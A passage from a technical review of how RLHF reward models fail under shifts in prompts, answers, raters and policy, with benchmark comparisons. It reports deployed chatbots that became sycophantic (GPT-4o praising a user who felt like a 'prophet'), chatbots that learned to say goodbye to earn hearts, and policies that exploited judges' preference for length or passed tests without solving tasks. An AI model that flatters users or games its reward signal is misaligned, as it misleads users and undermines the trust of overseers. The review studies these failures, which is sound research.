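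The stricter verdicts are not necessarily correct. A person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the measure may automatically favour strict raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers could not easily screen for inconsistency when hiring.

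These repeated ratings show that people's judgments vary, but not that they drift in one direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) hypothesizes that long periods of stressful work do shift what raters reward in one direction, perhaps towards more emotionally validating answers. The reward model would then learn an average over the raters' states, just as it learns an average over different raters.

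If raters' good and bad days balance out, they act like random noise. If strain persists and shifts most raters' judgments in the same direction, collecting more labels under the same conditions will not remove the bias. Checking agreement between raters would not reveal the bias, because most of them would be making the same mistake. The hypothesis is untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer predictions and a pilot study plan but report no results, and most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than from comparing chatbot answers.

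### Real disagreement or no preference at all?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels do not record preferences. They examined 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different ratings to the same answer. They concluded that the person had no real opinion in 57% of these cases, as with the reply to "Hello". In another 32%, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, depending on what came to mind. These percentages apply only to ratings already known to be inconsistent, not to all labels.

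Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about disagreement. In two datasets where several people had judged each pair, raters clearly disagreed on 39% and 24% of pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, level of detail or an ambiguous request. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other. This suggests that most disagreement reflects taste or interpretation rather than carelessness.

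Both accounts could be partly right, because Ghafouri and colleagues compared a person with themselves, while Zhang and colleagues compared people with each other. A plausible reason for preferring the shorter of two answers does not show that the rater would choose it again next week, since a reader can nearly always find such a reason. A person may also have firm opinions about medical advice but none about a greeting. Asking the same raters to judge a sample of disputed pairs again would help separate the two explanations.

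The reason for a disagreement affects what developers should do. If a rater has no preference, developers can drop the label or improve the question. If two groups have stable, opposite preferences, dropping the disputed pairs would hide the disagreement, and the policy would still have to choose between the answers.

### Reward models that take account of the rater

The simplest fix is to give each rater a reliability parameter, as described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with the textbook. The reward is the same for everyone, but some raters follow it more closely than others. This could explain why one group prefers X 70% of the time and another only 55%. If the parameters are positive, they cannot explain a group that prefers Y, such as group B in the earlier example, because lower reliability moves a rater's preference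 for X towards 50% but never below it.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adjusts the scale for each rater instead. The method leaves the reward model as it is and fits a straight line that converts its score *r* into the rating that person *j* would give:

$$\text{rating}_j = \alpha_j\, r + \beta_j$$

Here α_j and β_j are the person's own slope and starting level (this β_j has nothing to do with the KL penalty). Few people supply enough ratings to fit a reliable line, so the method pulls each person's values towards the average. For the slope, the person's own estimate gets the weight

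$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

where τ² measures how much people really differ and V_j how uncertain the person's estimate is. On PRISM, this reduced the typical error in predicted ratings from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.6%.

Pairwise accuracy stayed at 68.3% because a rising straight line never changes which of two answers scores higher. For the same reason, this method cannot represent groups that prefer opposite answers. Much of its gain comes from learning how generously each person rates, and it improved predictions somewhat even when Raj scrambled the reward scores. It made predictions worse on two of three Llama-family models when they were trained to score coherence.

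Knowing a rater's demographic group was a poor substitute for knowing who the rater was. Raj tested six characteristics, including age, education and politics. Only gender had a reliable effect on the fitted lines, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in people's starting levels. This is compatible with the group differences that Ali and colleagues found, because two groups can differ on average while people within each group differ far more. Demographics may still help with some judgments. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) used them to predict individual ratings and matched or beat earlier methods on several datasets, for both familiar and new raters. The gains were largest on a safety dataset where raters disagreed a lot.

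Other methods predict how much raters will disagree without knowing who they are. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to output a mean and a variance for each answer, using every rater's label rather than the majority label. On one dataset its pairwise accuracy was 66.4%, about the same as an ordinary model's 66.3%. But when comparing a disputed pair with an agreed one, it ranked the disputed pair as more divisive 62% of the time. The ordinary model did so 46% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Developers could use such a model to find disputed pairs and treat them separately, though it would miss many of them. The researchers did not train a policy on its scores.

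If a dataset has only one label per pair, developers can try to simulate the missing disagreement. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to judge each training pair ten times, then trained the reward model to leave a wide score gap when the ten verdicts agreed and a narrower one when they were split. For questions with several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and the estimated share of people who would prefer each answer rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The test had only 150 pairs, and the estimated shares came from three annotators' guesses rather than a public survey.

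None of these methods can show what a new pool of raters wants without some labels from that pool. Driss and colleagues used a small set of trusted labels to decide how much each old example should count. Their method estimates how a slight increase in an example's weight would affect the finished reward model's loss on the trusted set, then raises or lowers the weight accordingly. For the maths, science and coding pairs, reweighting reduced the loss from 0.663 to 0.557. It also made the AI labels useful, since the weighted mixture of human and AI labels beat the human labels alone.

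With a fixed number of trusted labels, the best results came from using 250 to set the weights and training on the rest. A developer who switches to expert raters may therefore be able to keep much of the old data if the experts label enough new pairs to show which parts still apply.

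## Which shift was behind failures in deployed models?

Policy drift contributed to most published failures of learned rewards, but developers had sometimes also changed the raters. The best-documented case is from April 2025, when GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, flattered its users. OpenAI had started to reward the model for pleasing users, and reinforcement learning then amplified the behavior those users rewarded.

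### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 9*, a user felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this "incredibly powerful". By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

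The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can do this. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 points below a candid one, while the user-feedback reward scores it 0.6 points above. The flattering answer loses by 0.04 points if user feedback has 20% of the total weight, and wins by 0.04 if it has 30%. With a β of 0.05 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy would flatter 31% of the time in the first case and 69% in the second. OpenAI has not published its actual weights. Lambert suspects that the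 new signal overpowered the others because reinforcement learning tends to improve whichever objective is easiest to move, and agreeing with people is presumably easier than being right more often.

The new version did well in OpenAI's offline tests. People also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. OpenAI trusted the A/B tests over the testers' impressions and later called that decision wrong.

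### Which shift caused the flattery?

The thumbs reward was a rater change because it gave users' immediate reactions more weight in judging answers. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It is unclear how new the reward was. The first account describes thumbs clicks as an established part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second calls the reward "additional". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood it to be the first reward of this kind. The two accounts could both be right if OpenAI had previously used the clicks in some other way, such as to choose training examples.

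Policy drift came next, as reinforcement learning made answers agreeable more often, and perhaps more extremely, than the ones users had rated. Prompts had also changed, with OpenAI noting that people were asking for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. This probably made the flattery more harmful rather than causing it. The lack of a sycophancy test was not a distribution shift, but it allowed the other problems to reach the public.

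The public accounts don't establish whether the new reward predicted users' reactions correctly. If users did reward flattery, the reward was accurate but measured the wrong thing, and more clicks would only have reinforced the problem. If users disliked the more extreme flattery that training produced, the reward had failed under policy drift, and clicks on the new answers could have corrected it. The A/B tests support the first explanation, at least for first impressions, but user feedback was also among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the update within days. Comparing the predicted and actual shares of thumbs-up clicks on the new answers would help, but OpenAI has published neither figure. It also hasn't published a test that removes one change at a time, so even the role of the thumbs reward is its best guess.

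### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

A similar experiment at Meta shows that a reward model can predict users' reactions well and still reinforce bad behavior. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when Meta AI chatbot users would react to an answer with a heart. They added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, then tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each.

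| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Answers containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 0.72% | (baseline) |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The gain of 28% has a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 37%, so users clearly responded in the direction the reward model predicted. But people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, so the policy learned to say goodbye. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one trained hardest sometimes answered gibberish with repeated farewells.

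The main cause was using users' hearts as the standard, and optimisation then exaggerated its quirks. Drift may have added other errors. Before this experiment, the reward model's average scores correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts across ten versions of the chatbot, but Meta had not trained any of them directly for hearts. Han and colleagues do not report whether the repeated farewells earned hearts. Hearts are also a narrow sample of opinion, since only about one message in a thousand receives one.

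Thumbs clicks have similar problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studied them in Meta's chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and rarely gave one to an early clarifying question. The share of positive clicks also varied with the activity, so a reward model could predict clicks by recognising an activity such as romantic role-play, without judging the answer. A model like GPT-4o could therefore become sycophantic even if its reward model predicted every click correctly and its users did not particularly want to be flattered.

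### A drop in engagement at Meta

The chat characters are also the clearest case of policy drift in a deployed model. Nie and colleagues tested each new version on randomly chosen users for a week. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The exception, V12, barely changed how often people used the characters (+0.05%) and reduced engagement among active users by 2.9%.

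On user traffic, the reward model had scored V12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, above the 50 to 65% range for successful versions. On internal traffic, which came from testers and other staff, it did so only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy towards answers that the reward model could not score reliably. The gap suggests that the prompts mattered too, because the policy's apparent gains on user traffic did not carry over to internal traffic.

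The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. The next three versions stayed within this limit and engagement rose again, but a single failure is little evidence for an exact threshold, especially since each version also changed other things. V12 also used many more emojis than earlier versions, but this cannot fully explain its failure, because emoji use had also jumped in V11, which increased active users' engagement by 18.2%.

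A rater change may also have contributed to V12's failure. Nie and colleagues cite that failure as one reason to keep predictions of users' clicks out of reinforcement learning and use them only to help select training examples. This suggests, but does not prove, that V12 had been trained directly on such predictions.

### Goblins

Some habits spread even though each answer looks harmless. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for other answers to the same tasks.

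No rater change is apparent, and the failure only partly fits policy drift. The reward's preference for creatures appeared in most of the data, and optimisation amplified it. A single goblin metaphor may also have deserved its high score for playfulness. The problem was repetition across answers, which a reward that scores one answer at a time cannot detect. OpenAI doesn't explain how it built the reward, so it may have been a prompted AI judge rather than a model trained on preferences.

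The goblins also appeared in conversations where the Nerdy reward had never applied. The policy had carried the habit over to new prompts, so this prompt shift affected the policy rather than the reward model. OpenAI then reused some of the policy's answers as training examples, which probably reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and had the same habit.

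A habit can grow during training for reasons other than the reward model. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that their reward model scored, so that it could not reward them directly. The policy's emoji use still rose from an average of 0.2 per answer to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the policy copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

### Problems that developers caught earlier

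Developers have described a few similar problems noticed during training. The Chinese company MiniMax used a language model as a judge and found that it preferred longer answers regardless of the quality of their reasoning. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), more varied training data, adversarial examples and changes to the judge's design often failed to stop the policy from exploiting this preference. The company therefore monitors answer length during reinforcement learning and recalibrates the judge when answers grow longer without getting better. The judge had this preference before the policy was trained, but it caused damage only as the policy drifted. MiniMax gives no figures for the size of the problem.

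In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn that policies exploit a model-based reward in more ways as training continues. For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, they relied on human-written examples and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps. For reasoning tasks, they used fixed rules to check the answers.

Policies can also exploit fixed rules, for instance by passing a program's tests without solving the task. But these failures don't come from distribution shift in a learned preference model. The checking program has no preference labels to become outdated, and it applies the same rule to familiar and unfamiliar answers, so if it accepts a bad answer, the rule was incomplete from the start.

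In an older example from Anthropic, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes early policies that recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. In conversations designed to provoke harm, crowd workers had picked the more harmful of two answers, so the data showed the model what to avoid but included few thoughtful responses. Training then pushed the policy toward the highest harmlessness scores, where data was sparse. Anthropic partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

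### How developers refresh their preference data

In 2022, Anthropic responded to drift mainly with iterated RLHF, pooling old and new comparisons each time it retrained the reward model. It deployed several versions of the policy at once to keep the answers varied.

Anthropic trained two policies with the same settings to check that the benefit did not come just from having more data. One policy's reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models. The other's was trained on the same number of comparisons, split equally among answers from early models, best-of-N sampling and policies already trained with RLHF. Crowd workers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that including comparisons of newer answers helps, but differences in prompts may also have contributed, because each policy was trained on prompts from its own comparison data.

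Meta followed a similar routine for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. It collected human preferences in weekly batches, eventually more than a million comparisons, and trained five successive versions of the policy. *Llama 2* (2023) warns that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" unless it is trained on answers from the latest policy. Meta also checked its policies with a second reward model, trained on public data, and saw no sign that reward scores were diverging from human preferences. It suggested that the regular updates might be the reason but did not train a comparison policy without them.

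More recent figures come from Nie and colleagues, who retrained their reward model on four batches of labels between September and December 2024. Annotators judged answers in saved conversations or in their own chats with a character. The table shows each model's pairwise accuracy on the newest batch in its training data and on the next, unseen batch.

| Newest training batch | Saved chats, same batch | Saved chats, next batch | Live chats, same batch | Live chats, next batch |
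|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| October | 72.1% | 55.7% | 64.4% | 51.0% |
| November | 72.5% | 61.9% | 62.8% | 54.6% |

Within a month or two, accuracy fell by 11 to 16 points on saved chats and to little better than guessing on live ones. Retraining with the next batch restored it each time. The annotation guidelines hardly changed, so new instructions are an unlikely cause. The policy and the users' prompts did change between batches, and the annotators may have too.

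Gradual policy drift doesn't fully explain the pattern either. The September model was about as accurate on saved chats from December (57.5%) as on those from October (57.2%), although the policy had more time to change by December. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from features that pairs in one batch share, such as characters or annotators.

In another test, Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier versions. Training on the newer prompts increased the engagement of active users by 10.6%. Each prompt included the chatbot's own earlier replies, so this test also combines new prompts with policy drift. The gain could come from training the policy on more relevant prompts rather than from more accurate reward model scores.

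### How much does this practice reveal?

Companies keep paying for new labels, which is evidence that reward models go out of date, but weaker evidence that policy drift is the reason. A new batch also brings more data, recent prompts and examples of new features such as image generation, so developers would have reason to collect it even if drift did no harm. Anthropic's comparison of equal amounts of data is more informative because it rules out the amount of data as an explanation.

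The published failures are also a biased sample. Developers rarely publish problems they catch before release, and the few who do seldom report how often those problems occur. Users easily notice a habit that appears in millions of conversations, such as flattery or mentioning goblins, and optimisation tends to produce such habits. A reward model that misjudges unfamiliar prompts may cause only scattered bad answers, and one that reflects the wrong raters may lead to slightly worse answers for some groups. Neither is likely to prompt a public post-mortem, so prompt shift and rater change may cause more harm than the published cases suggest.

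## Which shifts do current benchmarks test?

Benchmarks could reveal problems that never lead to a public post-mortem, but they test the three shifts unevenly. Most combine unfamiliar prompts with answers from several language models. None of the main benchmarks contains answers from a policy trained against the reward model under test, and few have labels that would show the effect of a change of raters.

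### Construction of the main benchmarks

A reward model benchmark is usually a fixed set of prompts, each with two or more answers and a label for the best one. RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first in wide use. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that RewardBench's 2,985 pairs come from older chat tests, adversarial examples, correct and buggy code, and requests that a model should or should not refuse.

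Several later benchmarks reuse these prompts. According to *RewardBench 2*, RM-Bench varies the style and length of the answers, reWordBench adds typos and paraphrases, and M-RewardBench covers other languages. RMB instead takes users' prompts from WildChat, and its labels come from an AI judge. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) reports that RMB has 25,845 test items covering 49 practical uses. JudgeBench is much smaller, with 350 pairs of answers from GPT-4o and 270 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026).

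Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, has two parts. One contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Arena, the website where people compare models' answers. The other contains 2,555 prompts from standard tests, each with 32 answers that a program can mark as right or wrong. The table also includes RMGAP, the 2026 benchmark that Zhou and Li used to test whether reward models take the prompt into account.

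| Benchmark | Prompts | Answers | Source of the label | What a low score can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mostly from older tests | Model answers, some with deliberate faults | Known faults and manual checks | Weakness on new prompts or answers |
| RM-Bench | RewardBench's | Right and subtly wrong answers in several styles | Correctness | Response shift in style or length |
| reWordBench | RewardBench's, altered | RewardBench's, altered | RewardBench's labels | Sensitivity to wording |
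| M-RewardBench | RewardBench's, in other languages | RewardBench's, in other languages | RewardBench's labels | Prompt and response shift together |
| RMB | WildChat users | Language models | An AI judge | New prompts, new answers or a different judge |
| PPE, human votes | Arena users | 20 models | Arena users | All three shifts, mixed |
| PPE, correctness | Five standard tests | Four models, 32 answers per prompt | Automatic checks | Poor choices among one model's answers |
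| JudgeBench | Questions with checkable answers | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Correctness | Response shift to stronger models |
| RewardBench 2 | About 70% unpublished user prompts | 20 models, plus some human-written answers | Mostly correctness | New prompts or answers |
| RMGAP | Language models | Language models, in four styles | Fit between answer and prompt | Neglect of the prompt |

A low score on most of these benchmarks has several possible causes. With reWordBench and M-RewardBench, developers can narrow down the causes by comparing the score with the same reward model's score on the original items. If accuracy is 90% on the originals and 80% on the reworded versions, the rewording lowered accuracy by 10 points. But the comparison doesn't show how far the originals were from the training data.

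### RewardBench 2

The Allen Institute for AI built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts. Most items have one right answer among four, so random guessing would score 25% on those. The best reward model in the 2025 paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1% across its six domains.

| Domain | Prompts | How the researchers set the label | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Agreement between two AI judges | 84.6% |
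| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks the instruction | 66.3% |
| Maths | 183 | Majority answer, then a manual check | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o with written rules, then a manual check | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | Other answers deliberately off-topic | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check | 81.2% |

The Ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without large gaps between the right ones.

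Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, but this drop does not measure a distribution shift. Part of it comes from comparing the correct answer with three wrong answers instead of one. A model that ranks the correct answer above one wrong answer 95% of the time would rank it above three only 86% of the time (0.95³) if its errors were independent. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scores 95.0% on RewardBench and 76.5% on RewardBench 2, so the format alone could explain about half of its drop.

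The prompts are a strength because the researchers took most of them from unreleased WildChat conversations and checked that none overlapped with 20 common tests. But a new request for a cover letter may still closely resemble thousands in the training data. A high score therefore shows that the reward model did not need to memorise the prompts, but not that it can handle an unfamiliar subject.

The answers are varied, but they come from models released no later than 2024. More than half of the Factuality items also use answers from models that the researchers had prompted to make subtle errors. When the researchers tried using only natural errors, the reward models did worse. Deliberate errors may therefore make a reward model look better than it would on a policy's own errors.

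RewardBench 2 is, by design, least informative about rater change. It uses labels based on correctness to avoid favouring some groups' preferences. Its safety domain excludes four kinds of request on which people may reasonably disagree, including subjective questions and requests that treat the model as human. If doctors replaced crowd workers as labellers, most of the remaining labels would probably stay the same. A reward model could therefore score well on RewardBench 2 and still poorly predict what a new group of users wants.

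### Partial tests of policy drift and rater change

A fixed set of answers cannot fully test policy drift, because the answers that a policy drifts towards depend on the reward model it trains against. PPE comes closest to testing this drift. For each prompt, the reward model picks the best of up to 32 answers from one language model, and a program checks whether the pick is correct. A larger set of answers is more likely to include a correct one, but also more likely to include a wrong one that the reward model overrates. On one set of coding problems, many reward models eventually made worse picks as the number of answers grew.

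Best-of-*N* is a mild form of optimisation. Its KL divergence is at most log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is about 2.5 for 32 answers. Frick and colleagues consider this similar to the shift in reinforcement learning, but some training runs go much further. For example, the divergence passed 200 in runs by Wolf and colleagues.

The closest benchmark to a test of rater change is *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which argues that general standards such as correctness and helpfulness overlook preferences that depend on the user. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes it as a test of whether a reward model follows one user's criteria when the answers have similar overall quality. This resembles a change of raters, but a reward model that receives the user's criteria has information that an ordinary one would lack after such a change.

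Other new benchmarks test reward models on longer answers. DeepResearch RewardBench (2026) covers long research reports, which most earlier benchmarks leave out. Long-form RewardBench (2026) tests whether a reward model's judgment depends on an answer's length or on where an error appears in it. Both can reveal response shift in reward models trained on short answers, though the prompts usually differ from the training prompts too.

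If the older benchmarks tested different shifts, they should rank reward models differently. For 17 reward models, *RewardBench 2* reports correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 between RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and the two parts of PPE. But three of the 17 were very weak models that almost any test would rank last, which raises the correlations. Without them, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.78 between RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, and about 0.46 between RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes. Fourteen models are too few for a precise figure, but human votes seem to capture something that tests of correctness miss.

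### Why a benchmark score is not a measured shift

To measure a shift, researchers need to know what the reward model was trained on. Often they don't, and public test prompts can end up in the training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the developer Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from a training set of about 80,000 because they overlapped with RewardBench's prompts. A test prompt can therefore be in one reward model's training data but not another's, so a difference between their scores may reflect their training data rather than how well they handle a shift.

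In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by choosing new test items for each comparison. They rewrote prompts from six older tests and collected answers from 20 language models. They then compared ten reward models two at a time. For each comparison, they selected the ten pairs of answers on which the two reward models disagreed most and used Claude Sonnet 4 to pick the better answer in each pair.

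The model at the top of RewardBench 2 came last, agreeing with Claude on 25% of its pairs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which scores 75.8% on RewardBench 2, came first with 92%. These figures are relative because when two reward models prefer different answers, Claude can agree with only one of them. The average agreement rate is therefore about 50%, however good the models are.

Luo, Cao and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that fixed benchmarks overestimate some models. It could also mean that Claude's preferences differ from the labels those models were trained on, which would be a change of rater. Human judgments of the same 450 pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

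### Other datasets as tests of distribution shift

When researchers call a test out of distribution, they often mean only that it comes from another dataset. Le and colleagues used such tests to study weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. Researchers use this setup to imitate a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

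For each dataset, they trained a small model with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on half of the labelled pairs. They then used it to relabel the other half and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the new labels. For comparison, they also trained 8-billion-parameter models on the original labels. The tables show the accuracy of the comparison models from the Llama family.

| Trained on | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
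|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

| Trained on | Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

Across the Llama and Qwen families, models trained on a different dataset scored 5.2 points lower on average than models trained on the dataset used for the test. The average drop was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. Training on the small model's labels with the standard method lowered scores by a further 1.2 points, so changing the dataset reduced scores much more than using weaker labels did.

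But a different dataset was not always harder. On PKU-SafeRLHF, models trained on either of the other harmlessness datasets beat the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF by 3 to 7 points. The model trained on RAIL was even more accurate on PKU-SafeRLHF than on RAIL. Accuracy on a new dataset therefore depends partly on how clear-cut its pairs are and how useful the training labels were, as well as on how much the two datasets differ.

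Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the results whether the prompts, the answers or the labelling caused a loss. Prompts average 565 tokens (words or parts of words) in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, while preferred answers average 389 and 56 tokens. Several people graded each HelpSteer3 pair, whereas Anthropic's raters only chose one answer. UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4.

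Their remedy, called representation anchoring, discourages the reward model from losing general knowledge as it learns from one dataset. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\,\text{mean}\big(\lVert H_{\text{trained}} - H_{\text{original}}\rVert^2\big)$$

where *H* stands for the hidden states that the model computes for the answer's tokens in its final layer. The second term penalises the model for moving these states away from those of a frozen copy of the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

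Anchoring reduced the average gap on other datasets from 6.4 points to 5.5 and lengthened a typical training run by about 14%. Since the gap was already 5.2 points with the original labels, the method mostly removed the extra gap caused by the weak labels. It made transfer worse in one case, where a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 fell from 59.4% to 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues did not anchor a model trained on the original labels, which would have shown whether the method also reduces the gap caused by the shift itself.

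*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison. Its reward model compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, keeping mainly the information that predicts preferences. On Anthropic's data, which it was trained on, it was about as accurate as a standard reward model, at roughly 73%. On two tests that the paper calls out of distribution, it scored 66.6% against the standard model's 65.4% (AlpacaEval) and 46.9% against 40.6% (TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods). TruthfulQA's questions offer several choices and its labels depend on truth rather than preference, so the standard model's fall from about 73% to 40.6% does not measure the effect of a distribution shift.

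Miao and colleagues isolate prompt shift better in another experiment. They trained reward models on AlpacaFarm prompts, ran reinforcement learning on either AlpacaFarm or Flan prompts, and evaluated the policies with a gold reward model. With the standard reward model, the policy did much worse on Flan, while with InfoRM it stayed fairly stable. However, the gold model had also been trained on AlpacaFarm, so its scores on Flan may be less reliable.

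### A test that changes one part at a time

Researchers could separate the shifts by collecting a set of labelled pairs for each one and keeping everything else the same. LeVine and colleagues did this for prompts and answers by translating them, but they did not change the raters or train a policy. A fuller experiment would need six sets of pairs.

| Set | Prompts | Answers from | Raters | Cost |
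|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Old | Starting policy | Old | 3,800 labels |
| Prompt shift | New | Starting policy | Old | 3,800 labels and new answers |
| Response shift | Old | A different model | Old | 3,800 labels and new answers |
| Policy drift | Old | Policy trained against the reward model, paired with the starting policy | Old | 3,800 labels and one training run |
| Rater change | Old | Starting policy | New | Up to 3,800 labels on the baseline pairs |
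| All three | New | Trained policy, paired with the starting policy | New | Up to 3,800 labels and new answers |

With accuracy near 70%, about 3,800 pairs per set would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point loss at the 5% significance level. About 1,400 would be enough for a 5-point loss. The rater-change set can be smaller because it reuses the baseline pairs, which removes some chance variation. The last set shows whether the combined loss is larger or smaller than the sum of the separate losses.

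The whole test would need up to 23,000 labels, about twice the 12,190 votes that Frick and colleagues collected to compare policies trained with nine reward models. For a small policy, the computing would probably cost much less than the labels. Standard RLHF with a 1-billion-parameter policy took Ackermann and colleagues about nine hours, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model can score all of RewardBench 2 in about eight minutes.

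The sets may still differ in difficulty, as PKU-SafeRLHF did. Researchers could have two raters judge each pair and compare the reward model's accuracy with how often the raters agree, though this would require roughly twice as many labels. To test policy drift, each pair should also contain one answer from the trained policy and one from the starting policy. If both answers came from the trained policy, they might share the feature that the reward model overrates, and the error would cancel out.

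Researchers could reuse most of these pairs for other reward models trained on the same data. But the sets with a trained policy need a new training run and new labels for each reward model, because policies trained against different reward models give different answers.

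## Do benchmark scores predict how well the trained policy turns out?

A reward model's benchmark score predicts fairly well how good the model is at picking the best of several answers, but it is much worse at predicting how good a policy reinforcement learning will produce. A very low score is a useful warning. Among reward models with decent scores, though, a few extra points of accuracy seem to matter less than how well the reward model suits the particular policy.

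### Best-of-16 and reinforcement learning

*RewardBench 2* tests its own scores in both uses. The researchers used Tulu 3 8B SFT, the Allen Institute's fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to generate 16 answers to each prompt in seven sets of maths, coding, knowledge and instruction tasks. For each of 113 reward models, they then measured the quality of the answers it scored highest. This quality had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores.

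The researchers also trained the same language model against 17 of the reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They averaged each policy's results over nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1 on this average.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, with training data that covers the PPO prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
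| The same, but with training labels deliberately reversed | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, but trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

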